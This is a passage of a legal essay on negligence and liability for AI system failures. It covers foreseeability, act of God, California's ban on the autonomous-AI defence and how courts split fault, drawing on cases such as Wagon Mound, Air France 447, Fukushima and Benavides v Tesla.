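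Deployers also know their own sites better than developers do. The courier firm's drivers may know that the underpass behind the depot floods after an hour of rain, which the developer's maps don't show. The developer may know that its training images included four flooded underpasses, all in daylight. If neither tells the other, the firm has no particular reason to keep the car in after dark.

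## Would a court treat such a failure as unforeseeable?

Suppose the injured cyclist sues the developer for negligence, and the developer argues that nobody could have foreseen the accident. A court would easily reject this argument if it asked whether a careful developer should expect its cars to meet deep water, but it might accept the argument if it asked whether the developer should have expected this car to float off this road and hit somebody. Both questions apply the same test to different descriptions of the harm. Lawyers call the breadth of the description its level of generality, and judges have no fixed rule for choosing which level to use.

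### Where foreseeability enters the claim

Foreseeability comes up at three points in an American negligence claim. A judge considers it in deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. A jury considers it in deciding whether the defendant breached that duty by being careless, since nobody can guard against a danger they have no reason to expect. The jury considers it again under "proximate cause", the rule that a careless defendant pays only for harm closely enough connected to the danger it created.

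The role of foreseeability in deciding whether a duty exists varies by state. Much of the disagreement goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard dislodged a passenger's parcel of fireworks and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should decide whether her injury was too remote. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how states still differ. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there is a strong policy reason against one. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

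A judge who describes the harm narrowly when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty can end a case before a jury hears it. Kentucky's highest court changed its approach in 2013 largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims this way.

Juries deciding whether a defendant was careless usually consider the whole range of dangers the defendant created, not only the harm that occurred. The tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, on whose work Abungu draws, gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. When juries decide proximate cause, they consider what actually happened. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", and even after proving carelessness, a claimant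 can still lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected.

### An oil spill, a paraffin lamp and a burning rat

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australian courts, held that the wharf's owner could not recover for the fire. The crew could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

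The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided in their favour. On the evidence in this second case, a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire and could have avoided it at no cost. Lord Reid suggested that the evidence had changed because the wharf's owner had good reason not to argue in the first case that anybody could have foreseen a fire. It had let its own welders carry on above the oil, and a claimant's own carelessness was then a complete defence in New South Wales. A courier firm that sues its developer has a milder version of this problem, because proof that the developer should have expected a flood tends to show that the courier should have too.

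In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it happens in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break and left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. The Lords accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but anyone could expect a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

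In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a young employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed the employee. Mississippi's Supreme Court upheld the award to his family because using gasoline near an open flame is dangerous whether or not a rat is involved. In 1938, a New York court took a similar view of a case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

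Texas law, which would probably govern the courier's accident, supports the same conclusion. In *Nixon v. Mr. Property Management* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court required only that an injury of the same general character be foreseeable, not the particular accident.

### The same flood described two ways

The developer's lawyer would describe the courier's accident in detail. At night, on a road that had rarely flooded, the sensors detected water of unclear depth. The software slowed the car, but a surge lifted it and it drifted sideways across a junction, unable to steer, and hit a cyclist. Nothing like that had happened in testing. The cyclist's lawyer would describe the accident more generally, saying that a car drove into floodwater, went out of control and hit somebody.

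The cyclist should win this point under the reasoning in *Hughes*. Losing control is the obvious danger of driving into deep water, and hitting somebody is an obvious result. The sideways drift doesn't change that, just as the paraffin explosion didn't defeat the claim in *Hughes*.

One way to decide how generally to describe the accident is to ask which precaution the claimant says was missing, and to ignore any detail that would not have changed its effect. Software that stopped the car before deep water would have prevented this accident whatever the road, the hour or the direction the car drifted. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement* comes close to this approach by limiting liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless.

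The cost-benefit test for negligence supports the same approach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated a defendant as careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. Suppose a fleet's cars could injure somebody in a flood through 1,000 different chains of events, each with a yearly chance of one in 100,000, and each injury costs $5 million. The expected loss from any single chain is $50 a year, which would justify almost no precaution. But software that stops the cars in a flood would prevent all of them. Together they have a yearly chance of about 1% and an expected loss of about $50,000, so the software is worth adding if it costs $20,000 a year. A court that counted only the chain that occurred would find the software too expensive, whichever chain it was, and excuse the developer.

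Some consequences would still fall outside the broad description. If the stranded car blocked a drain and the water ruined an archive in a basement two streets away, the developer might well succeed in arguing that flood damage to a building is a different kind of harm from a collision. The defendant made a similar argument in the first *Wagon Mound* case. A flood from a burst water main would fit the description more easily. The cause would be new, but the car would still have driven into deep water and the same precaution would have worked.

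The system's own outputs may also count as evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to show which hazards the manufacturers knew about, and proposes treating an AI system's predictions and risk scores the same way. Evidence that the system had detected the hazard, as Waymo's car had detected the water in San Antonio, would badly weaken a developer's claim to have been surprised. But a detector that raises a hundred false alarms a day will usually have flagged something before an accident, so a flag from it proves little about what the developer should have understood.

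If a court describes the failure broadly, the courier firm could also have foreseen it, because the firm knew as well as the developer did that a car might meet a flood. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that describing AI failures as a general class helps show that somebody owed a duty, but argues that this does not help a court divide fault among several parties.

Deployers can respond that they know less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and that users cannot always foresee them. It also predicts that claims against users will become easier as the dangers become common knowledge. This is already happening to lawyers. Some who filed cases invented by a chatbot blamed the technology's opacity, an excuse that Restrepo and colleagues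 reject. The lawyer who signed the document faces the immediate consequence. The software's supplier may also be liable, which Restrepo and colleagues think is more likely since a New York trial court let claims against ByteDance over the design of an algorithm proceed.

### Whether AI needs a different test

Some scholars doubt that the usual foreseeability test works when an AI system causes the harm. Yavar Bathaee asked how a reasonable person could foresee a system's behaviour if its builders could not. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe systems that act partly at random, change as people use them and adapt to new settings. They conclude that courts will often be unable to trace the harm to a human decision, and propose replacing that inquiry with strict liability or no-fault compensation schemes for particular sectors.

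Abungu argues that an AI system's unpredictability should count against its developer, and should not be a defence against people the system injures, because developers accept unpredictability in return for performance. Abungu compares them to the designer of a coffee machine, who specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out but does not ask where the water comes from. AI developers similarly define a task as getting the most accurate answers and let the training process find its own rules. A simpler program, such as a decision tree (a fixed series of yes-or-no tests), would be easier to predict, but developers usually reject it because it is less accurate. They also choose to give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps.

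The proposed reform is narrower than the argument for it, covering only personal injury claims against developers of agents that work with little or no human oversight. In states that examine the facts closely at the duty stage, judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as foreseeable. In states that presume a duty, only extraordinary reasons such as national security could defeat it. The rules on carelessness and proximate cause would not change.

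In Abungu's example, a hospital's AI agent schedules operations and puts a heart patient too far down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue at the duty stage that nobody could have anticipated that interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and the case might end there. Under the proposed rule, the family would reach a jury, but they would still have to prove that the developer had been careless and that the death was not too remote a result.

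This seems a sensible answer to early dismissals, but the theory behind it is weaker. Nobody knows how to drive a car through a city with a decision tree, so a developer could reply that the predictable alternative would crash more often. Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits, which sounds more like an argument for strict liability than for negligence. The theory also adds little in the San Antonio case, where the problem was the car's poor response to water it had detected, rather than an opaque decision.

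Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that no special rule is needed. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and current AI systems fail in recognisable ways, such as a wrong diagnosis from diagnostic software or a crash by a self-driving car. Deployers know that the output may be wrong, so the question, as with any other risk, is whether relying on it was reasonable. Herbosch concedes that a future AI with general abilities might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable.

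The concession matters because Herbosch's reasoning assumes that each system does a specific task. That assumption fits a driving system better than a general-purpose agent with access to a company's email, payments and computer code. But the access people give an agent largely determines which categories of harm are foreseeable. A firm can foresee financial loss if it connects an agent to its bank account, and a fire if it connects one to a furnace.

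The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose 2024 paper Abungu discusses, also favours broad categories but would apply them to proximate cause. He would hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues warned in the same year that nobody could tell how courts would decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable. Abungu adds that different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. This happened in the two trials over the Los Angeles canal.

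In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes that courts deal with the uncertainty through presumptions. People can predict one another fairly well because they share common experience, but this doesn't work with AI. Rane notes that when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had no concept of a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Courts would therefore presume that an AI system's behaviour is unpredictable, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of the system's behaviour, having independent testers try it on realistic uses, opening the data and code behind the tests to outside checking, and reviewing the system again before anyone used it for something new.

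Unpredictability helps the defendant in an ordinary negligence case, but it hurts the defendant under Rane's presumption, because the developer knows that its system will behave in surprising ways and the people it surprises do not. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, had already compared this situation to *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), in which a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire. Rane argues that a pattern of erratic behaviour should not excuse those responsible for an AI system, just as it does not excuse a person.

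The weakness of disclosure is that it could shift some responsibility to victims. Rane suggests that a developer seeking to do this to a pedestrian would have to show that it had given enough warning, perhaps with a label on the car. But a cyclist cannot do much with a label, and it would not tell anyone how the car handles floods. Disclosure to the courier firm or a regulator would be more useful, because either could keep the car off the road.

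The cyclist may find causation harder to prove than foreseeability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for dealing with AI accidents, but concedes that even the detailed investigation of the Uber crash may not show whether human oversight, sensor programming or wider flaws in the AI caused it.

### If everything is foreseeable

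The developer's best argument against these proposals is that a standard under which everything is foreseeable does not limit liability. Every developer knows that its system will sometimes fail, so if a court asks only whether some malfunction might injure somebody, the answer is always yes. Foreseeability would then no longer separate careless developers from unlucky ones, and negligence would become strict liability without a legislature having chosen it. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related argument, which Abungu tries to answer, that making people pay for harm they could not have foreseen is unlikely to make them more careful, because they would not know what to do differently. Hindsight makes the problem worse, since after an accident almost any chain of events looks like something somebody should have considered.

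Ordinary driving suggests an answer. Every driver knows that cars kill people, and no court would excuse a careless driver just because nobody had foreseen the exact collision. Yet drivers are not liable for every crash, because the claimant still has to prove that the driver did something wrong. Foreseeability is easy to show in these cases, so liability usually depends on whether the driver was careless.

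An AI developer might train its software on flooded roads, test it thoroughly, set a cautious threshold for stopping and tell the courier which conditions it had not covered. If the car still misjudged one patch of water, the developer could likewise admit that floods were foreseeable and defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Abungu relies on this defence to answer the worry that broader liability would discourage useful inventions. Abungu also replies to Esper and Keating that courts would still consider foreseeability at the later stages, and that an easier duty test might encourage developers to choose more predictable designs.

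These replies are convincing about duty, but the objection is still good against a claimant who tries to prove carelessness from a broad category alone. A jury can't tell from "the system might malfunction" what the developer should have done. If the claimant has to name a precaution, they will need to describe a more specific hazard, such as deep water, fog or a new hospital scanner, and both sides can bring evidence about that. A developer should win if nobody had reason to think of the hazard and no sensible general precaution would have covered it.

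### Could the error itself be an act of God?

A developer that lost the argument over foreseeability might still plead act of God. It would have to show that a grave natural event, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen or resisted, was the sole cause of the loss. It could argue that the storm was such an event or, more boldly, that the model's error was.

An AI system's error is not a natural event, because people chose the training data, the goal of the training and the threshold for stopping. The result may be as hard to predict as the weather, but a storm is natural because no person makes it, not because it is unpredictable.

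Errors are not extraordinary either. Developers measure error rates because they expect errors, and a large fleet will repeatedly encounter even rare ones. If cars make 10,000 trips a day, an error that occurs once in ten million trips will happen about every three years. Errors are also not usually irresistible, since the car could have stopped, a remote operator could have stepped in, or the courier could have kept the car in the depot.

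The hardest part of the act of God defence is showing that nature was the sole cause. Courts that follow the Kentucky rule, under which any human contribution "humanizes" the whole event, would reject the defence. The more generous Oklahoma rule allows it if the defendant was not careless, but such a defendant would not be liable in negligence anyway. The defence could therefore matter only where liability is strict, as in product liability. There the claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, and a court that finds that a defective design was a cause has already found a human contribution.

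If a tornado threw a parked self-driving car into a cyclist, the developer could plead act of God with some confidence, because the software would have made no difference, just as the bridge made none in the North Dakota case of *Frank*. But the AI would not have failed in the tornado example.

A few natural events can make a computer fail directly. Cosmic rays occasionally change a value in a computer's memory, and nobody can predict when. Engineers have known about this for decades, however, and can use memory that detects and corrects such errors. A solar storm far beyond anything on record might be exceptional enough to count as unforeseeable, but the claimant would still ask why the car had no safe way to stop when its electronics failed.

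International law has a broader defence, force majeure, which does not require a natural event. Under articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state can plead it if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The defence fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk. Albader (2023) argues that a state could not use this defence when an autonomous weapon attacks civilians by mistake.

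Past practice leaves some room for treating weapons accidents as force majeure. The Commission accepted that bombs falling from a military aircraft in distress might qualify if nobody had been negligent. But in 1906, when French officers at firing practice killed an American on a passing ship, France had to pay although the death was unintended. Albader thinks autonomous weapons are closer to the French case, because states know the dangers, should keep testing the weapons, and choose to deploy them. This reasoning also covers hacking. A state can foresee hacking but perhaps cannot prevent it, yet it could have kept the weapon out of use.

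The rule about a state's own conduct resembles the American rule on human contributions and leads to the same result. The argument from deployment goes further than private law should, because if choosing to use a technology meant accepting every accident it might cause, no user of any machine would have a defence. That result is easier to justify for weapons, which are meant to kill and whose civilian victims had no say in their use. The argument would also be a poor guide to dividing a commercial loss. The state is the deployer in Albader's example, so the same reasoning in the courier's case would put the loss on the courier firm and leave the developer's share undecided.

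### California's ban on blaming the machine

Some defendants may make the simpler argument that the AI acted by itself. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

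The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill to ban this defence, acknowledged that nobody was known to have succeeded with it. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing that October. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

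Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It therefore covers deployers as well as developers. When an independent person's deliberate act comes between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, a court may hold that the act broke the chain of causation. The ban is most useful for stopping a defendant from arguing that an AI system's decision did the same.

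Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point, according to the California Legislature (2025). The final text lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, present evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and show the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", and claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

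If the courier's accident had happened in Los Angeles, the developer could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the car had decided to enter the water. It could still argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the accident, or that the flood would have swept away any car, however well it drove. It could also plead act of God.

A developer may argue that the model behaved so unpredictably that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This argument is difficult because it is close to the banned defence but also relevant to foreseeability, on which the statute allows evidence. A court could reasonably admit evidence of what the engineers knew, tested and might have learned, while refusing to let the developer argue that the system's independence excuses it. How much the ban achieves then depends on how broadly the court frames the question. The unpredictability of one decision hardly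 matters if the court asks whether cars that enter deep water hurt people, but if it asks whether anyone could have predicted that decision, the developer may get much the same result as under the banned defence.

The developer could also argue that the courier firm should not have sent the car out during two flash flood warnings, and the firm could reply that the software should have stopped the car. The statute permits both arguments but contains no rule for how a jury should weigh them.

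## How have courts divided blame between the maker of a machine and its operator?

A jury weighing the courier firm's decision to send the car out against the developer's choice of software would find few AI cases to guide it, but it could learn more from cases about other machines. An airliner crash, a nuclear accident and a collision involving Tesla's Autopilot all raised the question of how to divide blame between maker and operator. The law used a different method each time, and the method affected the result as much as the facts did.

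### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a storm over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. Alarms sounded and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, flying by hand without reliable speed readings, put the aircraft into a climb until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. All 228 people on board died.

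The autopilot had met conditions it could not handle and handed control back to people. Many developers want an AI system to do the same, so how French courts treated that failed handover is useful evidence.

Prosecutors charged both Airbus and Air France with involuntary manslaughter, and both companies blamed the pilots. A lower court acquitted them in 2023 because it found insufficient proof of a direct link between their alleged failings and the crash, according to Air Data News. The prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges but then appealed, which in France meant a complete retrial.

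On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the 2009 crash. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports separate failings for each. Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problem was and had not properly informed the crews of airlines flying its aircraft. Air France had not trained its pilots for iced-up pitot tubes or told them enough about the danger. The court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). An appeal would go to France's highest court, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence.

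This was a criminal case, so the court was punishing the companies, not dividing a loss between them. The two fines together come to less than €2,000 per death. They are equal because both companies received the maximum, so they do not show that the judges thought the companies equally to blame. The court asked whether each company had done its own job, and one company's guilt did not reduce the other's. This method works well when the maker and the operator have different tasks, but it would not help the courier firm and the developer, who would need to know how much each must contribute.

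The courts disagreed about causation. The pilots' mistakes came between the companies' failings and the crash. The first court found the link between those failings and the crash too uncertain, while the second held the companies "solely and entirely" responsible, leaving no share of the blame for the pilots. This would matter less in a claim for compensation, because an employer normally has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work. Likewise, a developer that blames a hospital's staff for misusing its diagnostic software is, in practice, blaming the hospital.

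### Fukushima

General Electric designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran it. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. The working reactors shut down automatically but still needed cooling. The seawall could hold back a flood of 5.7 metres, but the tsunami reached as much as 13 metres. The water flooded the building whose basement held the emergency generators, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

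Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and provides that nobody else is liable. Lawyers call this "channelling" liability to the operator. Under ordinary liability rules, a court might have divided the blame. Faure and colleagues cite reports that General Electric had known since the 1970s that generators in the basement were vulnerable to flooding, and they criticise both General Electric and the plant's operator for doing nothing about it. Several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, arguing that the suppliers' protection was unconstitutional, but the Tokyo District Court dismissed their claim in 2016.

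The operator's one relevant defence covers damage from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The government refused to treat the magnitude 9.0 earthquake as exceptional and held TEPCO fully responsible, because the coast is prone to earthquakes and experts had warned that one might cause an accident at the plant. This reasoning resembles the Californian judges' view that heavy rain is foreseeable in a rainy place, however much of it falls. Faure and colleagues think the government was right. But the government had an interest in this outcome, because the victims would have turned to the state if TEPCO had escaped liability.

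Channelling gives victims a single defendant and spares them from proving whether the plant's design or its operation was at fault. But it also makes them depend on that defendant's wealth. TEPCO's liability had no upper limit, but the government's indemnity covered only 120 billion yen. An OECD agency put compensation for the first year alone at 1.25 trillion yen. The state had to set up a fund to support the company, with contributions from Japan's other nuclear operators.

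The other drawback is that the supplier has little financial reason to fix a design it knows is weak. Faure and colleagues attribute such rules to successful lobbying by the nuclear industry. If a legislature treated AI deployers as Japan treats nuclear plant operators, the courier firm would have to compensate the cyclist in full. The developer would owe the cyclist nothing, although only the developer could change how the car responds to deep water.

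### What TEPCO's executives could have known

TEPCO had to pay whether or not anyone had been careless. Its executives were liable only if they had been at fault, which depended on whether they could have foreseen the tsunami. In 2002 a government research body had warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the east coast. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The executives asked outside engineers to study the method further and did not build new defences in the meantime.

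In a criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The Supreme Court made the result final in March 2025 for the two who were still alive. In a separate suit brought by shareholders on the company's behalf, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that order in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

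The 2022 judges considered the government's warning reliable enough to require action, and thought that making the important buildings watertight might well have prevented the accident. The criminal trial focused on whether the executives should have shut the plant down. The choice of precaution helps explain the difference, because closing a power station requires a far more convincing warning than fitting waterproof doors does. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. A doubtful test result may not oblige it to withdraw a product, but could still oblige it to warn customers, which costs very little.

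The company was liable because large earthquakes are common on that coast, but judges wanted convincing evidence of a tsunami high enough to flood that plant before they would find its executives at fault. Victims who had to prove fault would have faced the same, much harder test, and on the rulings of 2023 and 2025 they would probably have failed.

### *Benavides v Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes an accident on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The system held the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He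 then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

The Tesla detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away, and gave only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

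As in San Antonio, the car had detected the hazard and responded badly. Tesla said its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked vehicle. McGee admitted he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. He had a clear view of it for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Bloom let the case go to trial because an injury can have several legal causes and the claimants had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. She dismissed their claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. They had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as one, but under Florida law a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item. A flaw that every car shares is a matter of design, so someone suing over faulty AI would usually have to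 show that the design was unreasonable.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo, according to the Expert Institute. Tesla's share of that $129 million was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate claim, according to a Marquette University Law School comment on the verdict. Tesla does not have to pay his 67% share, which comes to $86.43 million, so the victims bear whatever part of it his settlement did not cover. The comment adds that if McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, a 67% share of the blame would have left him with nothing in most states. The courier firm would run the same risk if it sued its developer for its own losses and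 a jury found the firm mostly to blame.

With the punitive damages, Tesla would pay nearly twice the victims' compensatory loss, although it bore only a third of the fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the award makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can contribute a minor share to an accident and still have behaved very badly. Florida does, however, set a high standard for punitive damages in cases about car design, a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter", and it is doubtful whether Tesla's conduct met it. In February 2025 a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because it considered the system state of the art.

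Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, or at least to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages. Tesla put the cap at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, was pending in July, when business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. A ruling by early December would have been unusually quick.

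### Earlier incidents

In both the Paris and Florida cases, the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident was weak because something similar had already happened. French prosecutors pointed to earlier pitot tube failures on A330s. The Florida claimants relied on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. After investigating that crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended that carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the recommendation to six companies, and Tesla did not reply.

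Tesla now argues that Bloom should not have let the jury hear about other crashes, because they were too unlike McGee's. The dispute is again about how generally to describe the crash. If the missing precaution was a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, the relevant crashes are those that such a limit might have prevented.

TEPCO's executives had received a calculation, not a report of an earlier accident at a similar plant, and the courts ultimately did not hold them liable. It is plausible that judges trust incidents more than forecasts, though three cases under different legal systems cannot prove it. This would matter for AI because a developer's first evidence of a weakness is often a simulation or a laboratory test. After a first real accident, the developer would find it much harder to plead ignorance about a second.

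### Warnings and training

The Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France each for its own part, since Airbus had to inform the airlines' crews and Air France had to use what it knew to train its own. Air France's lawyer told the court that the airline "had the means to conduct high-altitude training" but had sincerely thought it unnecessary. The conviction suggests that a sincere belief is a poor defence for an operator responsible for deciding what its staff need to know.

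Tesla dealt with the driver, McGee, directly, without an intermediary such as an airline. The owner's manual, available on the car's touchscreen, contained a warning to use Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. According to Tesla, McGee never read the manual. He also got an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched the feature on. When he ignored repeated alerts, the car locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. This happened 23 times in three months of ownership. He frequently got around the lockouts by pulling over, putting the car in Park and then back into Drive.

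Tesla's records showed that McGee was misusing the system, but the company did not train him or significantly restrict his access. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received five audible warnings and been locked out once. These facts count against both McGee and Tesla, because he had every reason to know that he was misusing the system and the company had good evidence that its warnings did not work on him.

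A developer that supplies a hospital is closer to Airbus's position. It can reasonably expect the hospital to train its doctors if it explains which scans its software tends to misread. If it withholds that information, a jury could hardly blame the hospital for leaving it out of the training. A developer that also receives a record of each alert that doctors override or ignore has less excuse, because it can see whether the training is working.

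### Control over the limits

Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on Card Sound Road, although the road was outside the conditions for which it had said the feature was intended. The claimants said Tesla should have used geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved places. They pointed out that General Motors already did this with Super Cruise. Tesla replied that, under the industry standard for systems like Autopilot, the driver decides when and where to use them.

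The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers did not expect geofencing, cameras that watch the driver or automatic braking for objects outside the lane. It adds that braking for such objects could make a car stop for hazards that do not exist and cause a collision from behind.

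The point about braking is strong, but it does not answer the complaint about geofencing, which another manufacturer had made to work. The main difficulty with that complaint is causation. The claimants' experts accepted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone without Autopilot. They argued that he felt safe looking away because he trusted the car. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no specific study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. McGee did testify that he expected the car to avoid a collision, so the jury had a little evidence for this theory.

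Bloom allowed the jury to consider punitive damages largely because Tesla had declined to geofence Autopilot after the 2017 recommendation, although there was evidence that it could. On this reasoning, a limit that a developer only writes down is quite different from one it enforces. Suppose the manual for the courier's car had said "do not use during flood warnings", while the developer's software could have received the warnings and kept the car in the depot. The courier firm would be at fault for ignoring the instruction, but the developer would have to explain why it left the decision to a dispatcher at the end of a shift instead of building the limit into the car. If the developer had built in the limit and the firm had found a way round it, most of the blame would shift to the firm, unless the developer could see from its logs, as Tesla could, that the firm did this regularly.

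## How would today's law split an AI loss between developer and deployer?

Suppose a storm worse than any the developer tested for makes an AI system fail, and a blameless bystander loses $10 million. A jury finds both the developer and the deployer careless and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the deployer. What each company pays depends on how local law converts those percentages into damages and on how much money each company has.

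| Result | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Bystander bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both companies solvent | $6 million | $4 million | nothing |
| Several liability, deployer has only $1 million | $6 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Joint and several liability, deployer has only $1 million | $9 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Several liability, storm credited with 25% | $4.5 million | $3 million | $2.5 million |
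| Act of God defence succeeds | nothing | nothing | $10 million |

### When one company cannot pay

The percentages come from comparative fault, under which a court divides damages by each party's share of the blame. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the bystander has to collect from both and loses whatever either cannot pay. Florida follows this rule, so Tesla did not have to pay the driver's 67% in *Benavides*.

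Joint and several liability lets the bystander collect the whole loss from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the other for the excess, a claim called contribution. If both companies are solvent, the rule changes little. The bystander might take all $10 million from the developer, which would then recover the deployer's $4 million share. If the deployer has only $1 million, the developer pays the other $9 million and has a $3 million claim against a company with no money left. The choice between the rules mainly affects who bears the risk that a wrongdoer is bankrupt.

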